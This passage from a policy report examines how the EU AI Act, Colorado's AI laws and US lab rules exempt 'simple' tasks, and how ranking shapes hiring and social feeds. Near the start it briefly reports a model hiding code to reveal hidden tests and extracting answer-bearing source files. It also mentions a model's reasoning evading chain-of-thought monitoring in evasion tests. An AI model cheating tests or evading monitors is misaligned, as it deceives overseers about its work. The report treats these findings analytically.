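Replacing Sol with Astra cut the rate by a factor of nine, and adding automatic review to Sol cut it by a factor of five. Neither change made the tasks simpler, so a provider who describes only the task leaves out both changes.

These rates don't predict how often the models would misbehave in an ordinary office. OpenAI's two tests put models in situations that invite misbehavior, and the company designed both tests itself and reported that its newest model came first. METR notes that a test's prompts can also change how often a model cheats. In one case it describes, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A model with no access to such files couldn't cheat in this way, whatever its tendencies.

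Even so, the differences between models are too large to ignore when classifying a system. If a company swaps one model for another, the task remains equally complex, but the probability of harm may change by a large factor.

### Whether people notice the errors

In the formula for expected harm, an error does damage only if nobody catches it. Experiments offer some evidence that people struggle to check difficult work, and also that they don't bother to check easy work.

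There is stronger evidence that people miss more AI errors when checking is difficult. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, most of them using mazes, with 731 participants in total. A simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and it was sometimes wrong. People accepted wrong suggestions more often when the maze was hard. An explanation that made the suggestion easier to check reduced this on hard mazes but made little difference on easy ones, which people could check anyway. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced how often they accepted wrong suggestions. The results are consistent with people weighing the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

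In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021), participants estimated how many people were in a photograph and could then revise their estimate after seeing advice. They moved their estimates further towards an algorithm's advice when the crowd was larger and harder to count.

Professional skill only partly protects against accepting an AI's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Checking a suggestion requires reading the mammogram, so reviewers who read mammograms poorly will also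 struggle to catch wrong suggestions.

People can over-trust automated systems even on simple tasks. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs in a simulated computer system that sometimes gave false warnings or failed to give a needed one. The students acted on false warnings in about 66% of the simple scenarios and 52% of the complex ones. That is the opposite of what we would expect if simple tasks were safer, but the researchers concluded that complexity had no real effect on how much the students over-trusted the system.

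Rare errors can also be harder to catch, and a system that does an easy task well makes few errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects, in a task that resembled checking luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The participants weren't checking an AI, but the same effect in reviewers would make good systems less safe than their error rates suggest. If reviewers missed errors at these rates, cutting a system's error rate from 50% to 1% would reduce the errors that get through from 3.5% of cases to 0.3%, which is about a twelvefold improvement rather than a fiftyfold one.

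Automatic monitoring may also have a weakness on simple tasks. OpenAI often monitors its models by examining their written reasoning. It found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and attributes this partly to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks. On complex tasks, where Astra needs to write down more of its reasoning, it still seems to struggle to hide what it is doing.

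How hard a task is often has little to do with how hard the result is to check. A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. To check that software has copied a drug allergy correctly from a letter, someone has to open the letter, find the allergy and compare it with the record, which is nearly as much work as copying it by hand. An office that bought the software to save that work has an incentive not to check, so a wrong entry may stay in the record until a doctor relies on it.

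## How laws exempt systems that do simple tasks

Several laws exempt software because its task is simple, even though easy tasks can produce many errors and people often don't check for them. The EU's AI Act leaves some simple programs out of its definition of AI, and its Article 6(3) keeps some AI systems off the high-risk list. Colorado put a similar exemption into its AI law in 2024 and rewrote it two years later. US rules for medical laboratories have graded tests by complexity since 1992, long enough for inspectors to learn how laboratories handle the simplest tests.

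### Software too simple to count as AI

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider must first establish that its product is an AI system at all. The Act's definition depends partly on whether a system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. In separate guidelines from 2025, the Commission named four kinds of software that usually fall outside the definition:

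- software that only speeds up or approximates established methods of mathematical optimisation
- basic data processing, such as a database that sorts or filters records by fixed criteria
- programs built on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by rules its programmers wrote
- simple prediction, such as forecasting a shop's sales from its past average.

The Commission accepts that some of these programs can infer in a narrow way, but excludes them because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. Recital 12 of the Act (recitals explain a law's purpose) also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

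This definition concerns how a program works, which is a poor guide to what depends on its output. Suppose an employer gives each job applicant two points for a degree and one for each year of experience, and a spreadsheet sorts the totals. The spreadsheet is almost certainly not an AI system, so the employer never has to apply the filter. If a model learned nearly the same formula from past hiring decisions, it would be an AI system with a use on the high-risk list, even though both methods would put the same applicants at the bottom.

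One reason to treat a spreadsheet formula differently from a trained model is that anyone can read a two-line formula and object to it, whereas the model may contain an unfair rule that nobody wrote down. Data protection and discrimination law also apply to the spreadsheet. But a simple program isn't necessarily low-risk just because it falls outside the legal definition of an AI system.

### The filter, step by step

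A provider whose product is an AI system goes through five steps:

1. It checks whether the system's intended purpose is on the list in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the specific uses that the annex names are high-risk.
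2. It checks whether the system profiles people. A listed system that does so is always high-risk, and the filter can't exempt it.
3. It decides whether the system meets at least one of four conditions.
4. It documents its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service.
5. It registers the system in an EU database.

If the system passes, the Act's high-risk duties apply neither to the provider nor to the organisations that use the system.

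Task complexity doesn't affect the first step. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that assesses a company's creditworthiness from its balance sheet is not on the list. A system that assesses a person's creditworthiness is on the list, even if its calculation is no harder. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the list either. Human involvement matters only as evidence about the task, for instance that the system's work is preparatory.

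Profiling, the subject of the second step, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. It can be as simple as using people's age or height to predict how they will behave, though grouping them by those facts isn't necessarily profiling. The Commission describes a system that checks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. Such a system could meet one of the four conditions, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters who made the decisions, and so profiles them.

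The four conditions are easiest to understand from the examples in the draft guidelines:

| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt under this condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Converting scanned visa documents into text | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different decision |
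| (c) Detecting patterns in decisions or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) Preparatory task | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome for the case |

Conditions (a) and (d) overlap, but a preparatory task has to come before the assessment of a case, while a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. Condition (c) allows a system to do quite demanding analysis, such as finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, as long as the teacher has finished grading and a person properly reviews the case before changing any result.

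### No separate assessment of risk

The European Commission writes that once a system meets one of the conditions for exemption, there is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether it poses a significant risk. The Commission accepts that certain risks might remain. It tries to compensate by interpreting the conditions narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

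The provider's written assessment must describe the system's intended purpose and explain why its use is on the list. It must also explain which condition the system meets, how it meets it, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. The Commission doesn't ask for an error rate, the number of people affected or an estimate of how badly a mistake could hurt them. A provider could therefore complete the procedure without estimating any of the five factors in the formula for expected harm.

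In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to stop requiring registration of exempted systems. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the requirement in a deal that Digital Policy Alert dates to 7 May 2026. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the entry that the public sees. A provider still has to name the condition it relies on for the exemption, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it offers the system. National authorities can request the full assessment, reclassify a system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

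None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date for uses on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

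Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply have to comply only if their design changes significantly. High-risk systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer could therefore keep using an old CV-ranking program for years without its provider needing the exemption for simple tasks.

The guidelines are also unfinished. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a privacy-software company. As of early December, it doesn't seem to have published one. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission can change the four conditions or add new ones without a full new law.

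### Which simple tasks pass

Most of the effort to define the exemption's limits concerns condition (a), the narrow procedural task. Recital 53 gives three examples: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates. The European Commission adds others, such as a system that uses information in school applications to sort them by the grade each child is applying for, as long as it doesn't judge whether the child is suitable.

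The Commission's longest example is a system for visa files. The system could be exempt if it scans each file, converts the scans into text, puts documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. It would lose the exemption if it hid documents, ranked them in a way that evaluates them, or suggested what the visa official should do next. The Commission reasons that a value judgement about the data, including a score or a ranking, is likely to affect the assessment more broadly.

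The three clerical jobs used earlier as examples show that this line has little to do with complexity. The last column gives the result for each job under one interpretation of the draft guidelines, if an AI system does the job as part of hiring.

| | Component complexity | Coordinative complexity | Relational complexity | Likely result under the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy ten fields from 100 forms | 1,010 | 0 | 2 | May be exempt |
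| Order 100 applicants by a given score | 100 | 99 | 2 | High-risk |
| Score and order 100 applicants | 301 | 199 | 4 | High-risk |

Copying involves ten times as many cues as ordering, yet only copying is likely to qualify for the exemption. The two tasks have the same relational complexity. They differ in coordinative complexity, but the match with the legal outcome is probably a coincidence. Putting the applications in alphabetical order would take the same 99 dependent steps as ordering them by score, but it could probably qualify because it doesn't evaluate anyone. The next section considers whether a place near the top of a list in itself helps an applicant.

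Search tools are harder to classify. Recital 53 includes searching among its examples of preparatory tasks, but a search tool has to leave out some documents and order the rest. A keyword search that lists every match by date would be fairly easy to defend as preparatory. One that ranks evidence by estimated relevance comes close to labelling documents as useful or less useful.

### Simplicity or influence?

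The exemption can reasonably be read as a test of how simple the task is, as the words "narrow procedural task" suggest, or as a test of material influence, as the treatment of ranking suggests. Material influence means that the output affects the substance of a decision and so its outcome.

The text of condition (a) supports the simplicity reading because it describes a type of task and doesn't mention influence. A system has to meet only one condition and needs no further assessment, so it is hard to treat influence as an extra requirement. The Commission explains that a system that meets a condition "typically" doesn't materially influence the outcome, which suggests that the type of task is a proxy for influence, which is itself a proxy for risk.

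One of the Commission's examples also fits this reading better. A system that flags incomplete forms so that the office can return them to applicants could count as performing a narrow procedural task. The invented signature checker from the start of this report does almost the same thing. A strict test of influence would at least raise doubts about exempting such a system, because it can stop an application before anyone has considered it.

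The opening sentence of Article 6(3) supports the influence reading. It exempts systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission says that providers must interpret all four conditions in light of that sentence. Whether a task is preparatory depends mainly on its role in the decision and how close it is to the final human judgement. Difficult work, such as linking each conclusion in a finished report to the evidence for it, can qualify if it doesn't influence the decision, whereas ordering a list by score doesn't qualify even though it is easy.

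The drafting history can support either side. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no exemption, so every listed use was high-risk. In 2022 the Council suggested exempting systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, which is a test of influence. In 2023 Parliament preferred to ask whether a system posed a significant risk. The final text kept some of this language in its opening sentence but added the four task descriptions. Lawmakers may have replaced an open question about influence with a simpler one about tasks, or they may have meant the descriptions only as examples of low influence.

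The influence reading explains more of the Commission's examples, and ranking is very hard to explain without it. But that reading mostly covers the influence an output has when the system works properly. A program that converts CVs into tables isn't supposed to affect who gets the job, but it may decide the outcome if it drops the line that shows an applicant's only relevant experience. Under either reading, the filter largely leaves out the consequences of mistakes in tasks like this.

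The choice also affects what a provider has to know. To judge influence, a provider would need to know how officials or recruiters use the output, and it may know little about that before its first sale.

Another part of the Act deals with mistakes more directly. Components of regulated products can be high-risk if they are safety components, and the Article 6(3) filter doesn't apply to them. Under the amended text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore has to consider what happens if the component fails, even if its function is modest. The Article 6(3) filter has no equivalent exception.

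### When a credit score is a decision

The Court of Justice has considered, under a different law, whether a company can call its output merely preparatory. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies the figure to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data and the calculation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

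The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with insufficient scores.

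The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, since it hadn't decided anything. The bank couldn't explain the score either, since it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under the judgment, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how much the lender relies on it, and the complexity of the calculation makes no difference. A score calculated from only three variables would be a decision if banks followed it. This gives some support to the influence reading of Article 6(3), because the same court will have final authority to interpret the AI Act. The support is indirect, however, because credit scoring of individuals is on the Annex III list and is a form of profiling, so the filter wouldn't exempt SCHUFA's system anyway.

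The court could also look at how banks had used the score, which a provider can't do when it classifies a system that isn't yet on sale.

### Splitting and relabelling systems

The filter's critics expected companies to take advantage of it. In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations asked EU lawmakers to remove it, arguing that developers would decide for themselves whether the main rules applied to them. A company can take advantage of the filter without lying about what its software does, most obviously by dividing a high-risk system into simple parts or describing the system as being for something else.

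A company can easily divide a hiring product into parts. One part converts CVs into tables, a second standardises job titles, a third counts how many of the required skills each applicant has, and a fourth sorts the list. The company could present each of the first three as data processing. But the European Commission treats the combination as a single system if the parts have a joint purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about an individual. An exempt part then loses its exemption and doesn't exempt the whole. The same rule applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose.

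A part of a system can keep its exemption if it is separable and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. A CV converter could therefore be exempt when it fills an archive but high-risk when it supplies a ranking program, even if its task and error rate are the same in both settings. Here too, the test depends more on the system's influence than on the simplicity of its task.

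The answer works best when one company builds the whole product. If an employer buys the converter from one firm and the ranking program from another, the first firm may not know that they are being combined. The Act covers part of this gap, because a customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. But a small employer that connects two products may not realise that it has taken on those duties, and an authority would have to look beyond each product's registration to notice.

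To deal with relabelling, the European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes. A sentence in the terms of service that forbids use in hiring isn't enough to exclude that use if the provider's advertising shows recruiters using the product. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable.

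This should catch careless or half-hearted relabelling. It is less effective against a provider whose manuals, contracts and advertisements all exclude hiring. Such a system is outside the list even if some customers use it for hiring, because the Act separates intended purpose from foreseeable misuse. Responsibility may then pass to the customer, who probably knows much less about how the system makes mistakes.

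### Colorado's exemption

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) defined a high-risk system as one that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making it. It excluded any system "intended to perform a narrow procedural task", and that clause sets no limit on how much the system may influence a decision. Read literally, the clause could exempt a system that is a substantial factor in refusing someone a job, because the system's task is narrow.

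Nobody had to comply with that version, which was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the "high-risk" category and takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

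The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) still exempts narrow procedural tasks, but only if they neither generate a prediction or inference about a consumer nor materially influence a consequential decision or the process behind it. Consequential decisions are those about access to, or the terms of, education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services.

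Under the bill, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying. A tool that organises information for a human reviewer can remain exempt unless it also produces a ranking that influences the result. The bill also excludes calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning, much as the EU's definition of AI leaves out basic software.

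The new wording closes the literal loophole, but some cases remain difficult. The bill excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" from material influence. A system that checks benefit claims for signatures does clerical work, but a wrong result can also constrain what happens to a claim. A lawyer could therefore cite different parts of the definition to argue that the system is exempt or that it is covered.

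Colorado's attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and lobbyists are already arguing about how easily a system should count as having a material influence on a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects to a presumption of material influence in the October draft. He wants the attorney general to narrow it to match the statute. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

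Colorado's new law has a stricter exemption than its 2024 law, which never took effect, but it places lighter duties on companies whose systems aren't exempt. The 2024 law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, whereas Scace describes the new one as focusing mainly on notice.

### Medical tests graded by complexity

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) are a much older attempt to regulate by complexity. Congress passed them in 1988, after reports of careless laboratories misreading cervical smears. They classify medical tests as waived, moderate complexity or high complexity. Laboratories that do moderate- or high-complexity tests face regular inspections, must employ qualified staff and, for many tests, must analyse samples that an outside organisation sends to check their accuracy.

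The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates moderate from high complexity by scoring a test on seven criteria:

1. the knowledge needed to perform it
2. the training and experience needed
3. how difficult it is to prepare the reagents and other materials
4. how much control the steps need, for instance over timing, temperature or exact measurement
5. whether stable materials for calibration and quality checks are available
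6. how much troubleshooting and maintenance the equipment needs
7. how much interpretation and judgement the test requires.

Each criterion gets 1, 2 or 3 points, so totals run from 7 to 21. A total of 12 or less means moderate complexity, and anything higher means high complexity. A test that scores 2 on five criteria and 1 on the other two gets 12 points. If its reagents became harder to prepare and its score on that criterion rose by one, the test would move to the stricter high-complexity category.

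CLIA's scoring is much more definite than the phrase "narrow procedural task", because two assessors can compare their scores and see exactly where they disagree. CLIA gives every criterion the same weight, which avoids the problem of choosing weights that troubled researchers who used Wood's measure of complexity. This makes the total easy to calculate, but one point for judgement may not add the same risk as one point for maintenance.

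The seven criteria score how demanding a test is, and some of them, such as the one for quality-check materials, also give some indication of how easily staff can detect errors. None of them measures what a wrong result does to the patient, so a test for a serious infection and a test for a mild vitamin deficiency would get the same score if they used the same kind of equipment and steps.

Tests qualify for the waived category under separate criteria, not the seven scores. The law waives tests that the FDA has approved for home use and other simple tests with an insignificant risk of an erroneous result. The second group includes tests that are so simple and accurate that user error is very unlikely, and tests that pose no unreasonable risk of harm if someone performs them incorrectly. A test can therefore qualify because errors are unlikely, even if an error would be serious. Waived tests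 include rapid HIV tests and finger-prick tests that doctors use to adjust doses of blood thinners.

The FDA takes a test's simplicity as a reason to expect few errors, but a manufacturer that applies for a waiver generally still has to provide evidence about them. The FDA expects studies in which people without laboratory training perform the test, as well as deliberate attempts to make it fail, for example by using too little blood or storing the materials at the wrong temperature. Article 6(3) differs greatly, because it lets a provider exempt its system by describing the task.

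The weak point turned out to be oversight after a test was waived. A laboratory that does only waived tests must hold a certificate and follow the manufacturers' instructions, but there are no routine inspections and no federal requirements for staff qualifications. By 2004 more than half of US laboratories, many of them in doctors' offices and nursing homes, held this kind of certificate.

In 1999 inspectors visited a sample of these laboratories in Colorado and Ohio and found quality problems in about half. Federal inspectors then visited more than 4,000 across the country between 2002 and 2004, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the results in 2005. About one laboratory in eight didn't have the current instructions for its tests. About one in five didn't run the quality checks the manufacturer specified, and a similar share didn't routinely look for changes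 to the instructions.

The inspectors recorded poor practice, not wrong results, so the surveys can't show how many patients were harmed. They also don't show that waiving these tests was a mistake. A quick result in a doctor's office may help a patient more than a slightly more reliable one a week later, and laboratories doing complex tests also break rules.

But the surveys reveal a problem with the reasoning behind the exemption. The evidence that a test is nearly error-proof comes from people who follow the instructions, and the waiver removes the inspections that would show whether laboratories do. An exempt AI system could have the same problem if, for example, a provider shows that its document converter rarely makes mistakes on clean scans, but an office uses it on creased photocopies. The Act's high-risk rules would have required the provider to monitor the converter's performance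 after sale, but they don't apply to a converter that passes the filter.

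## How ranking changes what happens to people

Under the EU's draft guidelines, a system that only sorts job applicants by a given score would probably not qualify for the simple-task exemption, although any clerk could do the sorting. This makes sense if what matters is how people use the ranking.

### From scores to an order

Ranking sorts items, such as job applicants, patients or social media posts, by a score given to each one. The score may be as simple as a date, as in a feed that shows the newest posts first, or it may come from a large AI model. Once the items have scores, computers can sort them almost without error.

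Ranking hides the gaps between scores. If three applicants score 95, 94 and 40, the order alone doesn't show that the first two are nearly equal and the third is far behind. Each applicant's place also depends on everyone else's score. If only the top ten are accepted and software wrongly gives one applicant enough extra points to join them, the person who was tenth drops to eleventh and is rejected, despite being scored correctly. Checking the rejected person's file would reveal no mistake.

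An order affects people in three main ways:

- People look mostly at the top. An item's exposure is the number of people who see the list times the share who read as far as that item. A post in 300th place is still available, but hardly anyone will see it.
- A cut-off turns small differences into yes or no. An employer with time for ten interviews treats tenth and eleventh place completely differently, however close the scores are.
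- One system may order items for very many people. Workday, a US company, sells software that employers use to handle job applications. BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives a figure of more than 356 million applications through its recruiting product in 2024.

### Ten interviews for 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software scores them out of 100, and the employer interviews the top ten. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, an applicant needs about 83 points to get an interview.

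An extra point moves someone with a score of 60 up about 40 places, because so many applicants score near the average, but that person doesn't get an interview either way. Someone with a score of 82.8 is in about 12th place. An extra point moves them up only two or three places, but it gets them an interview.

Now suppose only the applicants in ninth and tenth place have a gap in their employment history, and a software update deducts one point for such gaps.

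| Applicant | Old score | Old place | New score | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1 | 8 | 84.1 | 8 |
| B | 83.7 | 9 | 82.7 | 11 |
| C | 83.4 | 10 | 82.4 | 13 |
| D | 83.2 | 11 | 83.2 | 9 |
| E | 82.9 | 12 | 82.9 | 10 |
| F | 82.6 | 13 | 82.6 | 12 |

The update changes only five places out of 1,000, so the two orders would score as almost identical on a test of agreement. But the update changes who gets two of the ten interviews.

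A deduction that affects a whole group can do more damage. Suppose the software takes points from half of the applicants, who are just as good as the other half. Over many such lists, the affected half would on average get these shares of the places:

| Points deducted | Share of the top 500 | Share of the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 43% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |

The same bias affects a group's chances far more when there are few places. The employer decides the number of places, so a description of the software's task wouldn't show how large the effect is.

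The effect of a ranking also depends on how many employers use it. Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers, each of which shortlists one applicant in ten. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they all use one ranking that puts her in the same place every time, the chance is 90%. Applicants get an average of one shortlist place each in both cases, so a count of missed interviews would be the same, but with a shared ranking the same people are rejected repeatedly. Real systems are less uniform than this, because they usually compare each applicant with a particular job.

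### Moving posts up and down

The most direct evidence on how ranking affects people comes from social media, where researchers can change the feeds of randomly chosen users and leave other users' feeds unchanged.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US election campaign, which *Science* published in 2025 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feed before they saw it. A large language model counted how many of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes each political post expressed, such as social distrust or opposition to working with the other party. The cut-off for counting a post as polarising was four attitudes or more, so a single attitude could decide whether a post stayed near the top.

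The study's 1,256 participants used their normal feed for three days, and then some got a modified feed for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved all polarising posts down the feed. People could still see the posts if they scrolled far enough, but exposure to them fell by 91%. In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension inserted polarising posts from other participants' feeds, about 11 a day on average. Only the first experiment tests the effect of order alone, since the second also added content.

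| Change compared with the unmodified feed | Polarising posts moved down | Polarising posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party after the study (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party while using the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on warmth after the study are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for moving posts down and −4.8 to −0.2 for adding them. The effects on emotions had faded by the final survey. A change of two degrees out of 100 is small for any one person, though Piccardi and colleagues equate it to about three years of the long-term change in hostility between American parties. It would matter mainly if a platform changed its ranking in the same way for millions of people.

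About three quarters of the participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, which suggests that a harmful ranking could go unnoticed. A user can spot a false statement in a post, but to notice that a post is missing from the top of the feed, they would need to know how the feed would otherwise have looked.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking that X itself used. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before. In that group, switching to the algorithm moved political opinions to the right:

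| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

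Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political attitudes. The sample for this comparison was about three times as large as the one for switching it on, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result.

The algorithm substantially changed what people saw. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average. But X's algorithm both reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The experiment measures their combined effect, so it is weaker evidence about order alone than the experiment that moved polarising posts down.

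### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found so little

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test during the 2020 US election, which replaced the usual feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Related experiments reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that neither changed attitudes. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concludes that the results show the limits of changing feeds to depolarise people.

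These results seem to contradict the ones from X, but there are several ways to reconcile them.

The Meta experiment only switched an algorithm off, and doing that on X had no effect on attitudes either. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm for seven weeks would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts if they had switched back. If the algorithm's influence lasts in this way, an experiment that removes it can't measure how much influence it had at the start. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but acknowledge that personality could still matter.

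The experiments also differed in what they changed. Piccardi's team removed almost all of one narrow kind of post from view. A chronological feed changes the whole mix of posts, and some of those changes may cancel out. For example, people given a chronological feed on Facebook saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content.

Finally, the studies covered different platforms, years and outcomes. The algorithm on X shifted opinions about current events, which probably change more easily than party loyalty. None of the studies can separate the effect of the platform from that of the period.

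Sorting Facebook posts by date, one of the simplest ways to rank them, showed people more untrustworthy content than Meta's far more complicated algorithm did. This is evidence against assuming that simple rankings are harmless.

### Language models that rank job applicants

Ranking a feed affects many people slightly, while ranking job applicants can decide who gets an interview. Several experiments in 2025 tested what happens when a large language model chooses among applicants.

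*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) compared CVs written by people with versions written by language models. The models tended to prefer CVs they had written themselves, even when the content was of similar quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own CVs. This advantage is unrelated to ability, and applicants usually can't know which model an employer uses.

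The order in which a model reads the applicants can also affect its choice. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for jobs in 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. When he swapped the names, the models still chose the woman more often on average. Most also tended to favour whichever applicant came first in the prompt. An employer could detect this order bias by running each comparison in both orders and checking whether the answer changes.

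A human reviewer may not correct a model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to select job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without a biased AI, people chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not choosing future colleagues, so they may have taken less care than a recruiter would. But recruiters are often in a hurry, and they use a ranking to avoid reading every application.

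These experiments measure who gets onto a shortlist, but not what happens to the people left off it. Missing an interview matters little to someone with other offers, but it may be very serious for someone who has been out of work for a year.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit is testing whether a company that supplies such rankings is responsible for their effects. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time.

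The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and labels the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". These labels create cut-offs, even though the task is easy to describe as clerical. If a recruiter opens only the applications marked "strong" or "good", someone just below the boundary for "good" gets no further.

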